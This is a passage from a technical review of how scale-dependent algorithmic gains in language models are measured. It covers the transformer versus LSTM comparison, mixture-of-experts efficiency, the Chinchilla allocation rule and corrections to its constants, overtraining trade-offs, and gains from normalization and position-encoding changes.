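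For each architecture, they fitted a parabola to the losses from the learning-rate trials at each size to find the best rate, and then a power law relating the best rate to model size. In the main runs they used 40 training tokens per parameter, about twice the compute-optimal number, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. From all these runs they took the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the points from 10^16 FLOP upward:

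Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The fits are close, with R² values of 0.999 and 0.980. The two curves cross at around 10^13 FLOP, well below the fitted range, and the transformer is ahead at every larger budget. Within these experiments, the gap rises from 7.9x at a total loss of 5.3 to 29x at a total loss of 4.4. The paper extrapolates the gap to about 77x at 2017 budgets and, for an older kind of transformer, 352x at 2023 budgets.

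| Source | Older method | Compute level | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Seq2Seq (2014) | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, older system | 61x |
| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT (2016) | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, older system | 9x |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Earlier translation systems | 7.7 × 10^19 and 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, older systems | 20x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly recurrent networks | 10^25 FLOP | 7.2x (3.3x to 45.7x) |
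| Gundlach and colleagues, measured | LSTM | About 10^15 FLOP, transformer | 7.9x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured | LSTM | About 3 × 10^16 FLOP, transformer | 29x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | LSTM | 2017 budgets | About 77x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | LSTM | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 352x |

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) provides some independent support from speech recognition. It reports exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, with the LSTM better at small sizes. The transformer's exponent is 18% larger than the LSTM's, compared with 39% larger in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, so the transformer's advantage also grows with scale in speech, but more slowly.

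### Which model's budget stays fixed

The saving and the catching-up multiplier differ whenever a gain depends on scale, and at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP they differ by a factor of about ten. Readers can calculate both from the published coefficients.

| Model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Its reducible loss | Compute the other model needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.31 | 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP (transformer) | About 365x |
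| Transformer | 0.76 | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP (LSTM) | About 3,600x |

The first figure is how many times less compute a transformer needs to match a huge LSTM, and the second is how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer's loss. The second comparison is at a much lower loss, where the curves are further apart. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the first figure by 1.9, and each tenfold increase in the transformer's multiplies the second by 2.4.

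Both gains are calculated from rounded coefficients and could easily be off by a fair amount. The same coefficients give about 7x and 25x at the two losses where the paper reports 7.9x and 29x, and rounding errors can grow over a long extrapolation.

The similarity between the paper's own 352x and the 365x seems to be a coincidence. The 352x refers to a "Kaplan transformer", which has several components in their older forms and follows an outdated rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Switching to the better rule, Chinchilla scaling, multiplies the gain by another 3.7, for a total of about 1,300x. The published curve for the model with older components gives roughly 1,400x if that model's budget is fixed, but only about 230x if the LSTM's budget is fixed. The paper therefore appears to use the larger, catching-up multiplier for its 2023 total.

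### Reconstructing the total for the field

Gundlach and colleagues estimated all progress between 2012 and 2023 by multiplying gains of 352x for the transformer, 3.7x for Chinchilla scaling and 2.6x for improvements that seemed to bring the same gain at every scale, including mixture-of-experts. The unrounded factors multiply to 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. The transformer accounts for 72% of the logarithm of this total, and adding Chinchilla scaling brings the share to 88%. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000x is 6.5 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the difference could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents.

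For a small developer training at 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations may add up to a gain of only about 20x, less than the 32x that a decade of Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would bring from hardware. If this is right, most of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress was available only to organizations that were also spending far more on compute.

The total depends on extrapolating nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the largest transformer run, which took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. To see how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they required the altered curves to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, a factor of 74. When they changed the slope but kept the coefficient fixed, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. This second test is too harsh, because the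 altered curves contradict losses that the experiment measured. The choice of irreducible loss had much less effect on the total.

The paper's headline figure has also changed between versions. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research group Forethought, quotes gains of 6x at about 10^15 FLOP, 28x at about 10^17 and 91x at 2017 compute budgets, with a total of 21,400x between 2017 and 2025. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 gives a total of 6,930x up to 2023, and the current version of the paper gives 3,360x. The totals cover slightly different years, but the gains at small scale have barely changed while the extrapolated total has fallen severalfold. It seems reasonable to trust the finding that the advantage grows with scale, and to treat any particular figure for 2023 as a rough guess.

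### Whether better tuning would help the LSTM

Researchers have spent years trying to scale transformers well but have not done the same for LSTMs. Poorly chosen settings would shift the LSTM's curve. If the settings also became steadily worse as the models grew, the curve would look too shallow, and extrapolating from it would turn that error into an enormous multiplier.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna et al., 2026) gives an example of poor tuning hiding a difference in slope. It tests a small change to the transformer that rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of an early layer. With its own tuned settings, the modified transformer had a better scaling exponent than the standard one. With the standard transformer's settings, its loss was 0.0078 higher at one model size and the better exponent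 disappeared.

Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately, removed dropout, and tried LSTMs with two layers instead of one. The two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size and had a lower exponent. Other settings, including the batch size, stayed the same as the models grew. The LSTM's gradients went back only 32 tokens at a time, a setting taken from an older recipe, which may have limited how well it learned longer patterns.

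The short training passages, only 128 tokens long, probably also favored the LSTM. Ho and colleagues note that transformers may be better suited to long contexts than recurrent networks, so tests with more than 1,000 tokens might show a larger gain. Better tuning could instead reduce the measured gain, and nobody has published a large-scale comparison that shows the net effect.

The result also applies only to the plain LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues excluded later variants because they wanted a method that was available in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a modern descendant, the xLSTM, performed better than transformers with the same compute. The paper's tentative explanation is that the most efficient xLSTM for a given budget has more parameters than the most efficient transformer. Since the xLSTM is also a recurrent network, part of the gap between the plain LSTM and the transformer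 must come from details of the older design.

### Mixture-of-experts

Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters and account for most of the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many parallel networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The total number of parameters can then grow many times while the number of active parameters, those that process a given token, stays about the same as in a dense transformer.

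Gundlach and colleagues took their constant gain of 2x from other studies because routing is difficult to get working in very small models. They regard the figure as an upper bound. A study of image models had reported slightly less than 2x, and language-model comparisons at equal FLOP suggested substantially less. One other paper reported more, but it didn't control for compute. Sanderson and colleagues chose 7x, based on an experiment in which Google's Switch Transformer trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same FLOP per token.

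Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough estimate in *Towards Greater Leverage*, for which they trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. Their measure, efficiency leverage, is another name for the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model. They found that the gain rises with the compute budget and as the share of active experts falls, and that experts of intermediate size work best. Their formula predicts a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its experts, and its coefficients imply that the gain increases by roughly a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute.

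They then tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. The dense model therefore used about seven times as much compute. The two models' final losses differed by about 0.01, and average benchmark scores were 45.5 for the mixture-of-experts model and 44.0 for the dense one. Scores on individual tests matched less closely. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the dense model scored 48.0 and the mixture-of-experts model 35.7. A multiplier of 7x describes the loss and the average well, but it would mislead someone who mainly cared about that kind of reasoning.

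Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) estimated an even larger gain in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They ran more than 100 experiments with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and varied the size of the experts. According to their fits, a dense model would need 20 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP, and more than 40 times as much once the budget exceeds 10^25. The fits also give a large difference in loss at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, with about 2.49 for the mixture-of-experts model and roughly 2.90 for the dense one.

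Tian and colleagues give three reasons for the difference between the two studies. They define the size of an expert differently, they tuned the settings for each budget while Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout, and their basic model activated 1 in 32 experts instead of 1 in 64. Activating a smaller share of experts raises the gain, so the two papers partly measure different designs.

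The projection beyond 10^25 FLOP is also weak because Krajewski and colleagues fitted an irreducible loss of only 0.47, compared with other groups' 1.68 to 2.01. Their formula predicts a loss of 1.37 at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the minimum those groups estimated for their own data. Irreducible loss varies with the text and the tokenizer, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but the difference is a good reason to trust the 40x less than the 20x.

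### When mixture-of-experts loses

An influential 2022 study by Clark and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the advantage shrinks as models grow. Krajewski and colleagues calculate that, by its results, dense models would be better above a trillion parameters. But Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Each expert receives only some of the tokens, so a mixture-of-experts model learns more slowly at first and needs a longer run. With a fixed dataset, larger models of both kinds are increasingly undertrained, and this hurts the performance of mixture-of-experts models more. Both later studies increased the data along with the model and found that the advantage grew.

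*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports the same effect at a tiny scale. Every mixture-of-experts design tested did worse than a dense model at 10 million and 20 million active parameters when trained on the usual compute-optimal 20 tokens per active parameter. With more training, mixture-of-experts did better than the dense model at both sizes. The shorter runs took about 10^16 to 5 × 10^16 FLOP, within the range of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. If Gundlach and colleagues had tested mixture-of-experts at their scale with the standard amount of data, they might well have measured a gain below 1x for a method that most leading developers now use.

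The evidence for a gain that grows with scale therefore looks stronger than the evidence for a constant 2x, and Forethought makes the same argument. Gundlach and colleagues say that newer ways of increasing the number of experts might depend on scale, but these fall outside the period they study. The question is still open in theory. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law rather than the exponent, which would make the gain about the same at every compute budget.

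### Counting parameters, memory and time

All these multipliers count only the arithmetic for active parameters. Using the total parameter count in the 6ND formula would reverse the result. The model with 17.5 billion total parameters would appear to have used 2.9 times as much compute as the dense model it was compared with, when it used about a seventh as much.

Total parameters do matter for memory, however, because the hardware has to store every expert, including those that a given token doesn't use. The same model therefore needs 2.9 times as much memory for its parameters as the dense one. Sanderson and colleagues add that large mixture-of-experts models need fast connections between processors, since tokens have to travel to whichever machine holds their expert. For a developer with plenty of memory and bandwidth, 7x may be close to the real saving in cost, but for someone with a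 single processor, the dense model might be the only one that fits. Tian and colleagues cite work by Ludziejewski and others which found that mixture-of-experts can beat dense models even with equal memory.

The gain is different again when measured in elapsed time. Krajewski and colleagues found that splitting experts into smaller pieces generally lowered the loss for a given number of training steps. But when they timed a small model on Nvidia A100 processors, splitting each expert into 16 pieces was worse than splitting it into eight, because the extra routing took too long. They still saw significant time savings overall. Tian and colleagues measured only theoretical FLOP and acknowledge that actual training time depends on the hardware and software.

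### Smaller gains that also grow

Recent work suggests that smaller changes to architecture can also produce gains that grow with scale. The most effective method that Chen and colleagues tested starts training a transformer with fewer layers, then makes it deeper by copying the middle ones between half and four-fifths of the way through. Together with their change to the signal between layers, this was worth 1.30x at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55x at 10^20, compared with a standard transformer with its own tuned settings. The gain grew by about 9% with each tenfold increase in compute, far more slowly than the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

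Chen and colleagues also checked their extrapolation, though over a much shorter distance than Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation to 2023. They trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest run in their fit, and its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. Their curves give a gain of 1.8x at that budget, and they project 2.7x at 10^25 FLOP. The larger run confirms only the new method's curve, so the standard transformer's curve is still an extrapolation at that size.

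The same model also matched an estimated benchmark score for the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, using about a twentieth of the compute. Chen and colleagues call this comparison indicative because the two models trained on different data. A reader who saw only the 20x figure could easily credit the new architecture with savings that came mostly from other sources, including six years of improvements to data and training recipes.

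### Progress against one reference and none against another

The different slopes also explain why Gundlach and colleagues find yearly growth of 63% when they compare mixture-of-experts models with LSTMs, but zero when they compare the same models with dense transformers. Developers can produce the 63% without inventing anything new, just by training the same design with more compute each year, because the gap between its curve and the LSTM's widens as compute increases.

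A forecast that uses such rates can count the same improvement twice. The transformer's scaling law already includes how much transformers improve with more compute, so a forecaster who starts from that law and then adds 63% a year for better algorithms counts the transformer's steeper slope again. The 63% would make sense only alongside the LSTM's scaling law.

If the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with scale, the zero is probably too low. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1x a year. At that pace, Krajewski and colleagues' rise from 20x to 40x over five orders of magnitude of compute would amount to about 9% a year, and Tian and colleagues' formula would give about 15%. Both rates are far below 63%, and they too would come from larger budgets, not new ideas.

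Forethought reports from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper that the total gain falls from 21,400x to 155x when compute is held at 10^18 FLOP. This could mean that algorithmic progress would nearly stop if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected budgets to keep growing. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for different methods and found more that helped at that size. The historical record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because leading developers' budgets grew throughout the period.

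## Chinchilla: the value of a better scaling law

In 2022, DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters, was trained on more than four times as much text, and did better on nearly every test. The finding behind it was a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. Following the rule requires no change to any component of the network, but estimates of its compute-equivalent gain for large models range from 1.6x to 46x.

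### Two rules for dividing a budget

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute and the number of training tokens as the 0.27 power, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." By this result, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text.

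Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different rule after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent relating the best model size to compute in three ways. First, they found the lowest loss at each level of compute across many training curves, which gave 0.50. Second, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and used a parabola to locate the best size, which gave 0.49. Third, they fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters and data (the Chinchilla formula) to all the final losses, which gave 0.46. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly three when compute rises tenfold. The usual summary is 20 tokens per parameter.

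Chinchilla tested the new rule at large scale. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did worse on only four of 62 tasks in another collection. Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same data, so the comparison isn't a perfect ablation. It also doesn't give a compute multiplier, because nobody trained a smaller model by the new rule to see how little compute would match Gopher.

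### Why the earlier rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not matched to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing the older result and then correcting one thing at a time. These are their exponents for model size on one of two datasets (the other gave similar results):

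| Experiment | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' setup | 0.84 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The series starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was 0.88 before they adjusted it for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates.

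The last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute of the larger models in the experiment by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%, which tilts the fitted line. Warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Many small models reached their most efficient stopping point before it ended or soon after, so they seemed to need more data than they did, and data requirements seemed to grow slowly as models got larger. Learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially but barely changed the best allocation.

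Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained most of the gap between the two exponents by parameter counting alone. They started from the Chinchilla formula, excluded the embedding parameters (the table that converts tokens into numbers), and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, which gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and analyzed the same runs both ways, getting 0.49 with all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings. The two papers weigh the causes somewhat differently, but both reject the learning-rate schedule as the main one. The counting error shrinks as models grow, so a rule that looked reasonable for small models became steadily less accurate as developers extrapolated it to larger ones.

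### Deriving the multiplier

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain without training anything. They took the Chinchilla formula as true, with its published constants:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They then assumed a developer who follows the older rule, which in their version is

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

Putting this N and D into the formula gives the loss the developer would reach. With the best allocation, the compute needed for a loss L is 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5. Dividing the developer's budget by this amount gives the multiplier:

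M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

At 10^23 FLOP, for example, the older rule gives 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. The formula's parameter term is 0.056 and its data term is 0.371, so most of the reducible loss comes from having too little data. A model with about 6 billion parameters and 380 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the multiplier is 7.3.

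M is close to 1 at around 6 × 10^18 FLOP, where the two rules give the same model, and rises to 1.8 at 10^21, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 46 at 10^25. (Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler power law for large budgets, but it omits the parameter term and gives only 3.0 at 10^23.) M measures the saving for a given budget under the older rule. If the better-allocated model's budget is instead fixed at 10^23 FLOP, a developer following the older rule would need about 26 times as much compute to match it.

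*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives much lower figures, from 1.75x at the scale of GPT-2 to 4x at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI describes this as 8 to 16 months of progress. M is 26 at PaLM's budget of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Ho and colleagues describe a different method, which finds the lowest loss under Kaplan and colleagues' own formula and then calculates how much compute the Chinchilla formula needs to match it. The two formulas come from different text and tokenizers, so this comparison may include differences unrelated to allocation. But most of the gap between 4x and 26x seems to come from the constants and the choice of what counts as Kaplan's rule.

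### The dispute over Chinchilla's constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the formula. They didn't have the data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a figure in the original paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the color. The published constants fitted these points badly and implied that the best ratio for a model of Chinchilla's scale was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, which their other two methods supported. The published confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

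There were two causes. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up. One of the lead authors of the Chinchilla paper confirmed this second mistake. The corrected fit is

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.3478 + 2,085.4/D^0.3658

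and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, so the correction supports the Chinchilla rule while changing the value of adopting it. Repeating the derivation of M with each set of constants gives:

| Compute (FLOP) | Rounded constants | Unrounded constants | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.5x |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7x | 3.0x | 2.4x |
| 10^23 | 7.3x | 5.6x | 3.9x |
| 10^25 | 46x | 33x | 17x |

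Much of the difference comes from rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, though this changes any predicted loss only slightly. The corrected figure of 2.4x at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would replace the 3.7x that Gundlach and colleagues used in their reconstruction of progress up to 2023. Their overall total should stay about the same, because they measured the gap between the LSTM and a well-allocated transformer and used M only to divide the credit. The transformer's part would rise from 352x to about 550x.

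The corrected fit has its own weakness here, because Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Those runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. The version of the older rule that Gundlach and colleagues use prescribes about 0.34 tokens per parameter at 10^23 FLOP and 0.04 at 10^25. If the five runs are representative of models trained on so few tokens per parameter, M understates how much compute the older rule would have wasted.

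### The rule on paper and the models people built

No developer is known to have built a model as this version of the rule prescribes. At 10^25 FLOP, the model would have 6.4 trillion parameters and be trained on only 260 billion tokens. By the same rule, the largest model Kaplan and colleagues trained was the right size for about 10^20 FLOP, so the 46x figure depends on extrapolating their advice by five orders of magnitude. They also warned that their scaling laws contradicted each other at large scale and would have to break down by roughly 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

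It's also unclear which version of the rule a developer would have followed. The 0.73 power law refers to the compute needed when training with very small batches. Kaplan and colleagues considered a larger batch size a better compromise between time and compute, although it takes twice as much compute to reach the same loss. Their separate formula for the amount of data in that case gives about 280 billion tokens at GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 used 300 billion. The version in M gives only about 100 billion tokens and a model of 513 billion parameters, almost three times GPT-3's size. Doubling the compute explains only part of this difference, because the formulas in the 2020 paper aren't entirely consistent with one another.

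Porian and colleagues write that the 2020 scaling law helped determine the size of GPT-3 and several later models. But after GPT-3, many developers seem to have followed its dataset size more than any formula. Gopher used 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3, and MT-NLG used 270 billion despite having three times as many parameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows what allocation rule the developers followed, so their calculation isn't evidence that the Chinchilla paper caused the gain.

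A better measure of the finding's historical value starts from models that developers actually trained. The formula can estimate each model's loss from its published size and token count, and then the compute that the best allocation would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Gain, rounded constants | Gain, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
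| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.0x | 1.6x |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 3.9x | 2.0x |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 6.3x | 2.9x |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 3.6x | 1.7x |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.2x | 1.0x |

These figures account for most of the disagreement. At GPT-3's budget, M is 11. Replacing the rule's hypothetical model with the real GPT-3 lowers the gain to 3.0x, and correcting the constants lowers it further to 1.6x. The last row is a check on the constants, since the rounded ones imply that Chinchilla itself wasted about a sixth of its compute. A gain of 1.6x to 3x therefore seems the best estimate for the large models of 2020 to 2022. This is an upper bound on the gain the paper caused, because another group might soon have found the same mistake.

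Developers could get this gain only if they had enough text. According to the corrected fit, the most efficient model with GPT-3's loss would have had 41 billion parameters and needed about 780 billion tokens, 2.6 times what GPT-3 used. But with less than a quarter of GPT-3's parameters, it would also have needed less than a quarter of the compute to generate each token. For a widely used model, that could easily be worth more than the 1.6x saving in training compute, and a multiplier based on training compute leaves it out.

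### Later fits of the law

Researchers have continued to test both the 20-to-1 ratio and the formula behind it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the original paper differed from those implied by the architectures it described, by up to 15.2%. They repeated the corrected fit with three ways of counting parameters, and the best ratio stayed close to 20 each time. Multiplying every count by the same factor left the ratio constant across compute budgets, but adding a fixed number of parameters to every model made it change with compute. Excluding embedding parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues did, causes a similar distortion because they make up a larger share of small models.

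The formula itself has come under more pressure. It adds a term for model size to a term for data, which implies that the benefit of more data doesn't depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined more than 500 training runs and found that it does depend on size. They propose raising the sum to a power:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Fitting k as well reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of their tests, with the largest improvements for models that had far too little or far too much data for their size. M(C) depends on predictions for such models. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a related problem. When all the runs used for fitting had the same number of tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla formula explained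 on average 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula only 50%.

The estimated gain is sensitive to small errors in the loss. Near GPT-3's scale, the total loss in the corrected fit is about 2.0, of which only 0.19 is reducible. A 1% error in the total loss is therefore equivalent to a factor of about 1.8 in compute, which is more than the estimated gain for GPT-3. Videau and colleagues tested both formulas on the largest models in their own set of runs, which they had left out of the fitting, and found that the Chinchilla formula was off by about 5% on average and theirs by 0.7%. Some of this error would cancel in a comparison of two allocations at the same budget, but probably not all, because the error varies with the ratio of tokens to parameters.

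The best ratio could also change again. Videau and colleagues find that the two formulas give ratios that differ by up to 100-fold at the budgets of the largest current models, and that theirs matches the measured optimum more closely. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. None of these later papers recalculates the gain over Kaplan's rule. They make a precise figure for that gain at 10^25 FLOP hard to defend, but they don't challenge the conclusion that models like GPT-3 were trained on too little data.

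### Training past the optimum

Many developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this deliberately to obtain a small model that is cheap to run, and that the 20-to-1 rule is optimal only for minimizing loss with a fixed training budget. The Chinchilla ratio expresses how far they go, as a multiple of the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. For a Chinchilla ratio r, the corrected fit gives the training compute needed, relative to an optimally allocated model with the same loss, as

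(0.513 × r^0.174 + 0.487 × r^(−0.183))^5.61

| Tokens per parameter | Chinchilla ratio | Training compute for the same loss | Model size for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.0x | 100% |
| 60 | 3 | 1.1x | 61% |
| 200 | 10 | 1.6x | 40% |
| 600 | 30 | 2.6x | 30% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5.4x | 24% |

The first steps away from the optimum require little extra compute. A developer who uses 200 tokens per parameter needs 58% more training compute and gets a model that is 60% smaller. Running a model takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, so the smaller model makes up for its extra training compute once it has processed roughly three times as many tokens in use as the larger, optimal model would have needed for training. A popular model can easily pass that point. The figures for 600 and 2,000 tokens per parameter are less certain because the Chinchilla formula is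 less accurate at ratios so far from the optimum.

Training at a Chinchilla ratio of 10 wastes as much compute as GPT-3 did by using too few tokens for its size. With roughly GPT-3's training compute, a developer could match its loss using a model of about 16 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. An observational estimate based only on loss and training compute would show no progress between the two, although the second model is less than a tenth of the size and correspondingly cheaper to run.

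## Normalization, position encoding and activation functions: adding up small gains

A current transformer differs from the 2017 original in many small ways, most of which researchers proposed and tested separately. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that frontier companies frequently find compute multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x (quoted in Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). If such gains multiplied, ten findings worth 1.2x each would together give about 6x, but experiments have produced different results on how closely combined gains match the product of the individual ones.

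### What the components do

Normalization rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them within a manageable range. LayerNorm, the original transformer's method, subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The original transformer normalized the main signal after each layer added its output, an arrangement called post-norm. Most later models use pre-norm, which normalizes only the copy each layer reads and makes training more stable.

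Position encoding supplies information about word order, which attention otherwise ignores. The original method, sinusoidal encoding, adds a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector. Rotary encoding instead rotates the two vectors that attention compares, the query and the key, by angles proportional to their positions. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the angles are mθ and nθ, so position affects the comparison only through the difference, (m − n)θ.

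The activation function is the nonlinear step in a feed-forward layer. GeLU is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones toward zero. SwiGLU applies two linear transformations to the input, passes one result through a similar curve, and multiplies it by the other. This requires an extra matrix of parameters.

### Changing one component at a time

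Gundlach and colleagues reverted one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, using 20 training tokens per parameter. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The table also includes results from two other groups.

| Source | Change | Parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | GeLU to SwiGLU | 3.6 million | 1.17x |
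| Gundlach and colleagues | Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | 3.6 million | 1.44x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Post-norm to pre-norm, both with RMSNorm | 3.6 million | 1.87x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LayerNorm to RMSNorm, both pre-norm | 3.6 million | 1.09x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Older to newer learning-rate schedules | 3.6 million | under 1.05x |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Adding LayerNorm | about 50 million | 1.84x |
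| Sanderson and colleagues | Adding LayerNorm | about 110 million | 1.42x |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Adding rotary encoding | about 50 million | 1.87x |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Adding rotary encoding | about 110 million | 1.35x |
| EleutherAI | Learned positions to rotary encoding | 1.4 billion | about 1.3x |
| EleutherAI | T5's relative encoding to rotary encoding | 1.4 billion | 1.1x to 1.2x |

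Gundlach and colleagues found that the inventors of a method usually reported larger gains than those measured in later comparisons. They trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and they expect the value of rotary encoding to depend on passage length because its inventors designed it partly for long contexts.

Sanderson and colleagues trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps on web text. To measure the gain from each modification, they divided 50,000 by the number of steps the modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. Their normalization figures aren't comparable with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because they seem to have compared LayerNorm with no normalization. They classify LayerNorm and rotary encoding as independent of compute, but the gain from each was noticeably smaller in the larger model.

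Some of the multipliers for the larger model are also hard to reconcile with the losses. Two forms of attention that use less compute finished with lower losses than the unmodified model, but their multipliers are below 1x, which is inconsistent with the paper's definition. Rotary encoding lowered the loss by 0.144 and LayerNorm by only 0.044, yet LayerNorm has the higher multiplier. The 1.42x and 1.35x figures are therefore weak evidence.

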